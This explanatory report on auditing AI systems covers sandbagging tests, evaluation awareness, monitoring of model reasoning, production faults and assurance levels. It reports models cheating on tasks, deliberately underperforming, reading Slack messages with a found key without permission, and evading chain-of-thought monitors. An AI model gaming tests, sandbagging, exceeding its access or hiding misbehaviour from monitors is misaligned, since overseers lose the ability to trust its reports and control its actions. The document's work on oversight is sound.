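Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. After training on a single correct example of the test task, every sandbagging model showed its full ability. The same training sometimes improved the decoys too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to know why its first score was low. The score after training is more useful, provided the developer lets the auditor train the model and someone can write a correct example.

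The contest resembles the Volkswagen case more than most tests of language models do, because people deliberately built the deception. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that learn to sandbag by accident may be easier to detect, and that models locked with a password may be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform for reasons of their own. The contest also had only ten models, counting the practice round, and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often a professional audit would miss a sandbagging model.

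### One set of runs, three results

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. There were over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

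GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. When it excluded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

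The same runs can produce very different success rates depending on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails two. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the testers discard the six, the rate is 50%, but it is based on only four tasks. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

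How to count cheating depends on what the auditor wants to know. Cheating is failure for a customer who wanted working software and didn't get it. An auditor worried about dangerous abilities should be less comfortable with the 11.3-hour figure, because a model that took a shortcut may also have been able to do the task properly. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's skill at the intended work, although breaking into a test environment is itself a worrying skill. All three figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

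METR considered none of the three measurements robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, but it based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI, not on the 11.3-hour figure.

Cheating doesn't always have such a large effect. After Claude Opus 4.6 found unintended solutions to some problems in a web-browsing test, Anthropic corrected one of the model's scores from 86.81% to 86.57%. An auditor should calculate the result under each scoring rule and report all the results if they differ much.

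### Tests built from real conversations

If a model recognises tests by their format, testers can build them from real usage instead. This worked well for GPT-5.2, which judged replayed conversations to be tests about as rarely as it did real conversations.

Replay is harder when a model uses tools, because testers can't let an unreleased model delete real files. Williams and colleagues had another model invent the tools' responses. To check how realistic this was, they showed a judge model a real ending and a simulated one, and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't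 tell the difference.

The results for Astra are less encouraging. In the replayed coding tasks, a judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI considers the 42.6% more informative because a mixture of models produced the original work. That is a fair point, but Sol showed awareness in only 2.8% of the same replayed tasks, so Astra, the newer model, seems better at noticing the simulation, or at least more likely to mention it.

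Astra still misbehaved in some replays. When it was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, it found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. An auditor can learn a lot from cases like this, but replay covers only situations users have already created. To test what a model would do with a chance to disable its own monitoring, somebody usually has to invent the situation, and the model may recognise that it was invented.

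### Examining the model's internals

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for signs that it is aware of being tested, even when its output doesn't mention it. They compare its internal activity on test-like text and on ordinary text, looking for a pattern that distinguishes the two. They can then suppress this pattern and rerun the test. If the model behaves worse, its awareness of the test was probably making it look safer than it is.

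The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that suppress the model's awareness of being tested, and Anthropic has since repeated them on newer models. For Claude Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two explanations from Anthropic. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggest, or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. Mowshowitz thinks testing which is right should not be too hard. He also notes that suppression reduced what the model wrote about tests but had little effect on its unwritten awareness, so the experiment may understate the problem.

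*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that internal measurements found a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, aware of being tested in about 29% of test scenarios. The summary suggests that behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable guide. This is partly reasonable, but the measurements can miss cases, and the scenarios that didn't arouse suspicion may have offered less temptation to misbehave. Suppressing awareness again made the model more cooperative with misuse, though it still misbehaved less than two earlier models did without suppression. Hobbhahn similarly reports that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced it.

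These experiments come closest to separating whether a model recognizes a test from how that recognition affects its behavior, because they keep the test the same and change only the model's awareness. They also require the model's weights, which is one reason Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have deeper access.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Much of the evidence about awareness and cheating comes from the reasoning that models write down. O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* therefore recommends that governments make sure this reasoning stays readable. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models against their chain of thought, since a model punished for writing about misbehaviour might keep misbehaving without writing about it.

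*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes Anthropic's methods because monitors can't catch reasoning that a model never writes down. It adds that the evaluator models came largely from the same family as the model they judged, so they may share its blind spots.

Astra makes the problem worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra writes less that would incriminate it than its predecessor did. Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. When the UK AI Security Institute tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out any reasoning, Astra had a 50% time horizon of 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

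OpenAI also told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, whereas it had caught nearly all of Sol's. Monitors that also see a model's actions are much better at catching flagrant misbehaviour such as breaking into a server, but they don't help much with sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra. There is no evidence that Astra sandbags without being told to.

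METR had raised a related concern in June. It took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because a developer that could detect this would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. But it said it could become more worried about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection. Astra came out ten weeks later and showed far fewer faults than Sol. In one test, Sol attacked decoy targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

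OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is better aligned. To support this, it built several of its tests after Astra finished training, so the model can't have practised on them. This is decent evidence that Astra didn't just memorise the right behaviour, but weaker evidence that it can't recognise tests in general. METR thinks traditional pre-release tests can't rule out learned evasion, because ruling it out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, such as evaluators placed inside the company might have.

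## How long does an audit's conclusion stay true?

Even if the auditors of the hypothetical June system ask enough questions, their grader misses nothing, and the model never recognises a test, their conclusion applies only to the system they tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems and the public keeps changing how it uses them.

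### What can change after the audit

A developer can change a model's weights without changing the product's name. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after the model's launch in May 2024, and each involved further training.

An employee of the developer can also rewrite the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) in minutes, without changing the weights. xAI relies partly on the system prompt to reduce many of the undesirable behaviours it tests for in its chatbot Grok, according to its *Grok 4 model card* (2025).

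Filters, tools and the rules that route requests between models can change just as quickly. Stored memories also differ from user to user. OpenAI has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made it more sycophantic (too eager to please), although it has no evidence that memory generally has this effect. An auditor would miss such cases when testing with a new account, which has no stored memories.

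Even if the developer changes nothing, people may start using the model differently. OpenAI noticed in 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Test questions that represented ordinary use well in 2024 would have included too few such requests by 2025.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at about that time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

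OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's usual checks, which the update had passed. Staff ran sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and experienced testers talked to the model. The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The test scores generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version.

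None of these checks measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users had responded well. The company later admitted this was the wrong decision. User approval is a poor test for flattery, since people often enjoy being flattered. Users' ratings may also have helped cause the problem. The update trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

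OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days to recognise the fault and about five in total to remove it.

OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and its release notes contained too little detail about them. An outside auditor who relied on public announcements would probably not have known there was anything new to test.

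### Anthropic's server faults

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three separate faults in the software that runs the models, not to the weights.

The first fault began on 5 August, sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic between its servers misdirected more requests, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally made models produce very improbable text, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer.

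The third fault had gone unnoticed for months. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a bug that sometimes made a model discard its most likely next word. In late August they removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance tests on such changes. Engineers also do spot checks and try changes on a small group first. These checks missed the fall in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users complained from early August, but at first the company couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Two weeks later, the fix reached the last of the cloud platforms that sell Claude.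 Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes of all the reported problems by 12 September.

Anthropic describes these as quality faults and doesn't report any effect on safety. But software that makes a model pick the wrong word could presumably also make it answer a request it would normally refuse.

An auditor's results could also have depended on where they bought access. On Google's cloud service, the routing fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. An auditor who sent 1,000 Sonnet 4 requests through Google would almost certainly have had none misrouted, while one who sent them directly to Anthropic in the worst hour should have had about 160 misrouted. Even two auditors using Anthropic's own service could have got different results, because once a user's request went to a wrong server, follow-up requests tended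 to go there too.

### xAI's changes to Grok's instructions

Grok answers people who mention it in posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed its system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. People who asked about unrelated matters, such as business software, received comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI admitted that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process for prompts.

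Users discovered the fault, and it was over within a few hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI didn't mention any tests of the altered prompt, and there were presumably none. In February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, the company had also blamed an unauthorised change, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes. After the May episode, xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

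The next failure came eight weeks later. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated some of the software around Grok and accidentally added old instructions to the ones Grok already had. The old instructions told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases unprompted, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports.

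xAI's testing procedure sounds reasonable on paper. A copy of its statement on *Groks instructies*, a Dutch-language website, says that the company tests each new model alone, then connects it to Grok and tests the whole system, including the prompt and tools, against the range of people found on X. xAI didn't explain whether it had put the July update through these tests. Staff saw the bad replies the next morning, and at 3:13 p.m. the company switched Grok off on X, about 16 hours after the update. The engineers then experimented with the instructions to find out which lines had caused the behaviour.

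The accidental update may not be the whole explanation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had deliberately added a public instruction telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

The incident caused a smaller one. Grok 4 has no surname, so when people asked for its surname, the system searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". This time the fault appeared because the contents of the web had changed. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI said it dealt with the problem by adjusting the prompts.

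### What a quarterly review would have found

A production review can examine what people asked the system and how it answered, which no pre-release audit can do. But it can find faults only after they occur. If a review starts at the end of each 90-day quarter and faults are spread evenly over the quarter, a fault begins an average of 45 days before the review. If the reviewers then take 30 days to report, the average delay is 75 days. Monthly reviews would shorten the average wait for a review to 15 days, but the total delay would still be 45 days if reporting took just as long.

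The delay matters more for a popular product. At 1.2 billion requests a week, a fault that makes one answer in a million harmful produces about 170 harmful answers a day, or roughly 7,700 in 45 days.

The four faults below would have waited longer than average if reviews had started on the last day of each calendar quarter.

| Fault | Began (2025) | How it came to light | Time until the company fixed or stopped it | Wait for a quarterly review |
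|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April | User feedback and company monitoring | About 5 days | 67 days |
| Grok, political replies | 14 May | Users | A few hours | 47 days |
| Grok, antisemitic replies | 7 July | Company staff saw the replies | 16 hours | 85 days |
| Claude, misrouted requests | 5 August | User complaints | 30 days to the first fix | 56 days |

Reviewers who only tested the current system would have missed all four faults, because they were gone by then. A fault that lasts L days has an L/90 chance of still being present at the end of a 90-day quarter, which is about 6% for a five-day fault and less than 1% for a 16-hour one. A production review therefore has to rely mainly on records.

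These cases make quarterly reviews look less useful than they are. They became public because users saw something strange and complained. Someone who asks for help with a weapon and gets it won't complain, so a fault like that could last for months before anyone looked for it.

A review can also check whether a company has kept its promises. On 30 June 2025, reviewers at xAI could have asked whether the controls it promised in May were in place, and whether they covered every way text could reach Grok's prompt. A week later, a software update let old instructions into the prompt. The review might not have prevented this, but people with time and access are more likely to check for such gaps than a program that watches for bad answers.

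Reviewers also have to decide which models each finding covers. Anthropic announced at least four models between July and September 2026: Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, so a review of that quarter would have had only about nine days of records for it, though it might be one of the most heavily used models in the next quarter. A single finding that "Claude" was safe from July to September would hide how little of the evidence was about Opus 5.5.

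Dividing the evidence among models also weakens each conclusion. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen answers and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate for the whole product. If the answers come equally from four models, each model has 2,500 answers and a bound of 0.12%. If each model's answers are also split equally among five configurations used during the quarter, each configuration has 500 answers and a bound of 0.6%.

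### Sampling private conversations

A random sample of records gives a fair estimate of how often a failure happens, but it is poor at finding brief faults. If Anthropic's routing fault had stayed at 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for all 30 days, a random sample of 1,000 of that quarter's requests to the model would have included two or three misrouted ones, and a reader might have mistaken their answers for ordinary weak ones.

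Reviewers would probably do better to start from the developer's log of changes and compare answers from just before and just after each change. This takes a lot of data when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 harmful answers per 100,000, at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 470,000 graded answers from before the change and as many from after it. That is too many for people to read, but a product with 1.2 billion weekly requests produces 470,000 answers in about four minutes, so an automated grader could detect the rise the same day if it had been set up to look for that kind of harm. OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy in April 2025, though it had plenty of conversations to check.

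The conversations may also mention medical problems, marital troubles and trade secrets. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can see them, especially those users haven't submitted as feedback. The company acknowledges that these limits protected privacy but kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to find the faults. Outside reviewers would presumably face limits at least as strict.

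Reading only the conversations that users submit would avoid much of the privacy problem, but the sample would be badly skewed. People submit answers that annoy or delight them. The users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it, and someone who had obtained dangerous instructions would not submit the conversation.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to give auditors sensitive material safely. The auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and only some of them could see the most sensitive records. An AI system could also summarise material that the company can't share directly. A summary has the same weakness as an automated grader, since reviewers can't see what it left out. Reviewers could reduce this problem by choosing the random sample themselves and planting some known failures in it, to measure how many the summariser reports.

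Technical protection is less advanced. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested its PySyft framework with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The tests used secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer chip that keep data hidden during processing, so that each side could protect its secrets during an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the partners had tried this only on small systems not in public use.

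### Checking as often as things change

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine each part of a company's work about as often as it changes. Governance, safety culture and security change slowly, so a thorough examination once or twice a year may be enough. Training runs, new releases and serious incidents would each trigger a separate review. The live system's behaviour, its configuration and its users' habits change fastest, so automated monitoring would cover them continuously, log each change, and raise an alarm when the system departed from what the auditors had approved.

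Under this scheme, the GPT-4o update would have triggered a review because it was a new release. The Anthropic and xAI faults came from changes that nobody regarded as a release, so only continuous monitoring had much chance of catching them quickly. Anthropic already ran regular quality evaluations, but after the faults it decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve real users.

Under the proposal, a certificate would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the system, and would stay valid only while they held. After a material change, the certificate would be suspended or downgraded until someone had reviewed the change. It could also expire on a fixed date. Brundage and colleagues point to aviation, where an organisation has to apply for an amended certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets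 the requirements.

The certificate for the hypothetical June system would lapse in August, when the developer let the system run code. The developer should have told the auditors about the new tool in time for them to review it before users got it.

Such a certificate helps only if people find out when it lapses. Brundage and colleagues imagine a public tracker, run by an oversight body, that shows each company's auditor and recent audit conclusions and is updated after material changes. The auditors also have to find out about changes that the developer doesn't report. A certificate that lapsed only when the developer reported a change would have remained valid for Grok on 14 May 2025, because xAI's own reviewers didn't know that anybody had altered the prompt.

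### Is the deployed system the one that was audited?

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, and at the second they expect auditors to confirm that the system they tested is the one people are using. An auditor can check the weights with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single number in the weights almost certainly changes the hash, so if the hash of the model on the developer's servers matches the one from the audit, the weights are the same.

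In Anthropic's case, this check would probably have found nothing wrong, since the faults lay in the software around the models. Auditors can also hash the system prompt, but they have to choose the right text. In the July incident at xAI, an update to other software added instructions to those in the prompt. A useful check would cover the model's full input, after the surrounding software has finished adding to it.

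Publishing the prompt doesn't solve this either. Willison found that a line xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies was missing from its published prompt history. He recommends that the public list update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt, which seems like an easy improvement.

Auditors can also keep a copy of the audited system, send it and the live product the same questions, and compare the answers. Suppose they ask each system 1,000 borderline questions, and the audited copy refuses 95% of them while the live product refuses 90%. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance, so something has changed. But if 0.8% of requests went to a faulty server that refused nothing, the live product's refusal rate would fall only to about 94.2%, and the auditors couldn't distinguish this from chance without a much larger test.

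Auditors should send these questions from ordinary accounts, on different platforms and at different times of day. Developers often try changes on a small share of users first, so an auditor's account may get a different version than most users get, even if nobody intends to deceive.

### What counts as a material change?

A certificate that can lapse needs a rule for which changes are serious enough to end it. Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding which errors matter, but Brundage and colleagues found no agreed equivalent for AI.

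The simplest rule, that any change ends the certificate, would be unworkable. The hypothetical developer made forty filter changes between July and December, about one every four and a half days. At that rate, it would make four or five during a three-week audit, so the certificate would be out of date before the auditors signed it. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against reacting too readily to changes.

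A rule that required a new audit only when a change looked large would have failed in the cases from 2025. OpenAI thought its update was subtle, and later concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Anthropic's worst week followed a routine traffic adjustment, and xAI traced Grok's behaviour to three lines of text.

A more promising rule would depend on what a change does. The developer would run a short set of automated safety tests after every change, and a large enough shift in the results would trigger a full review. Some changes, such as giving the system a new tool or removing a filter, would always require one. The replay method that Williams and colleagues published in 2026, which compares a new model with an old one on recent real conversations, could be one of the automated tests. It can miss faults, as it did with calculator hacking. The rule also has a broader limit,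 because developers can't set a threshold for a behaviour they haven't thought to measure.

The tests should compare each new version with the one the auditors approved, as well as with the version just before it. If each update may raise the rate of harmful answers by up to 5%, twenty passing updates can together raise it by 165%. Changes can also interact, as OpenAI found when several improvements that looked good separately produced a sycophantic model.

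Developers must also be able to act quickly in an emergency. OpenAI's first remedy for sycophancy was an edit to the system prompt late on a Sunday night, and a rule requiring a full audit first would have delayed it. A sensible exception would let developers make urgent safety fixes immediately and have the auditors review them within days. Restoring a version the auditors have approved should be easier still, provided that the filters, tools and server software around it haven't changed since.

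## What can one audit conclude, given its time and access?

Two audits of the same system can deserve very different amounts of trust. One auditor may have had three weeks and little more access than a customer has, while another spent a year reading the company's training records and interviewing its staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart. At each higher level, auditors get more time, see more, and rely less on the company's word. The level describes only how sure the auditors are, so they could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

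### The four assurance levels

The table gives the main differences. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. The last column gives their expectations as of January 2026, and their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

| Level | Time | What the auditors can see | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of the system, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
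| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months at least | Also some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of computer use, safety documents, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Also all models' weights, the training data, and any system, process or decision the auditors ask about | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
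| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself, and company buildings at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical June system tells its auditors that the system can't help with new kinds of cyberattack, that staff followed the company's release procedure, and that the company isn't secretly training anything more dangerous.

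AAL-1 auditors can test the claim about cyberattacks by running their own hacking exercises, but after three weeks they would report at most that they found no evidence against it. They would notice an ability that shows up in standard tests or a filter that plainly doesn't work, but they would probably miss an ability that takes a lot of skill to bring out. They can read the release procedure, but they won't learn whether anybody followed it. They also have little chance of finding something the company is deliberately hiding.

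Checking a company's release procedure requires an AAL-2 audit. The auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, read the checklists and approval records, and ask staff what happens in practice. In the sample conclusion for this level, they report that they reproduced the company's tests of dangerous abilities and confirmed that the company followed its release rules for this launch. They can catch carelessness or a company that showed only its best results. But they assume that the parts they sampled resemble the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could easily miss a secret training run.

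AAL-3 auditors look for secret training by tracing how the company uses its computers, a method Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting. Suppose the developer owns 100,000 chips, which gives it 9 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter, and the auditors trace 8.8 million of them to known work. A secret training run could then have used at most 200,000 chip-days, about 2% of the total. The auditors could report that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. This works only if they know about every chip and nobody has tampered with the logs. Brundage and colleagues accept that when the stakes are very high, someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity still wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit.

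At AAL-4, several separately chosen teams inspect buildings at short notice and take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering, and employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computers. The idea comes from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think such audits might one day verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. The sample conclusion is that the company has kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks. None of the sample conclusions for the four levels includes a finding that the company's systems are safe.

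An AAL-3 audit would take years, and the auditors could look at anything they liked. Nobody seems to have claimed one by November 2026, although some companies have begun to grant more of the access it would need. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company started giving a METR team access close to an employee's in October. In November, OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

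Even with every document and every weight, an auditor could still not know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has run ahead of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute.

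### When a correct finding misleads

Auditors can be right about everything they examined and still mislead readers about how dangerous a company's systems are. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. It can happen when a system's configuration drifts from the one audited, or when auditors overlook a riskier model. For example, an audit timed to a public launch can miss a model that only the company's own engineers use.

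A third cause is that parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose auditors confirm that the June model refuses 99% of requests for dangerous instructions, and that a separate filter, tested alone, blocks 99% of the same requests. If the model and the filter fail independently, only one request in 10,000 gets through. But if the same trick fools both, such as writing the request in a simple code, up to one in 100 gets through. The auditors have to test the model and the filter together to find the actual rate.

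A model might refuse to plan a break-in but help with each of its ten innocent-looking steps in a separate conversation. Or it might behave well as a chatbot but cause harm once someone connects it to tools and lets it run for hours. Testing the model alone can also overstate a system's risk, because a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk inside strong controls.

The last cause is security. A company may guard its public product well, with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, while leaving its stored weights or training computers comparatively exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditors tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two leading developers, and there are probably other cases that are not public.

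These errors are why Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions. Knowing how a company makes decisions also helps auditors judge its documents. For example, a safety report deserves less trust if its author would have lost a bonus by delaying the launch. A three-week audit is far too short to cover all of this, and Brundage and colleagues say that readers can learn relatively little about the company as a whole from conclusions at AAL-1.

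### Does deeper access find more?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for deeper access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. An auditor with white-box access has the model's weights and internal activity too, and can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer. They can also retrain the model to see what it is capable of. The paper argues that auditors should have the developer's training data, code, documents and internal test results as well, so they know where to look.

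A year later, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether auditors could find a goal the researchers had hidden in a model. Developers often train a language model using scores from a second model, called a reward model. The researchers trained their model on invented documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these flaws, and it learned to exploit others it had only read about.

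Researchers trained a model to have a particular goal, then gave four teams three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. The teams didn't know what the goal was or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included searching the data, examining the model's internal activity and questioning the model. The fourth team could only send questions and read answers, and it did not find the goal.

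This supports the case for access, but only weakly. Even if access made no difference, a single failure among four teams had a one-in-four chance of falling on the team with the least access. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. METR, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), found it unsurprising that auditors caught behaviour so broad, common and easy to trigger, especially when they could read the training data. METR thinks the results provide little evidence about whether Anthropic would catch a rarer or subtler fault.

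Newer work uses many more models and replaces the human auditors with AI agents. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An investigating agent questions a model over several turns, using whichever tools the researchers give it, and then predicts the hidden behaviour. The researchers can vary the tools to measure how much each one helps.

The agent did best with black-box tools that organise the questioning for it, which is some evidence against always starting an audit with the model's weights. One reason may be what the researchers call a tool-to-agent gap, where a tool produces the right hypothesis but the agent fails to make good use of it. A skilled person might get more out of the same tool. As in the earlier experiment, the researchers had planted the behaviours, so the results may not carry over to faults that arise by accident.

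So access to the weights may not always be the best way to find a hidden behaviour. The case for access to records is much stronger, because no amount of questioning will reliably reveal how a company trained its model. METR's review of Anthropic's report contains a good example.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the Claude models in use in summer 2025 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model putting a hidden weakness into software, tampering with its successors' training data, or copying itself out of the company.

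METR sums up the argument as three general claims about Claude Opus 4. It was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Opus 4.1 was similar enough for the argument to cover it too.

METR worked on its review from 20 August to 28 October 2025, about ten weeks. It read the full report, including passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, as well as a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from the company's alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that the company had not penalised the model during training for writing down thoughts about deception or other misbehaviour. Such penalties would have made the model's written reasoning poor evidence of good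 behaviour.

Anthropic first said that training pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nobody could have discovered this by talking to the model. It seems to have been an honest mistake that Anthropic's own staff hadn't noticed until METR asked.

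METR still had to take a lot on trust. To check the answers on the checklist, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat and let METR contact other employees privately, but METR interviewed only one person before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into successive models, and those estimates helped rule out a sudden jump in ability.

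METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. The last version of its review listed three significant disagreements and nine minor ones, down from six and seventeen in an earlier draft. METR thought a model might learn to conceal bad goals without ever reasoning about it in writing. It also thought Anthropic had claimed too much confidence that evaluation awareness hadn't affected its alignment tests. And it couldn't tell how Anthropic had decided that some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data, were too complex for the model.

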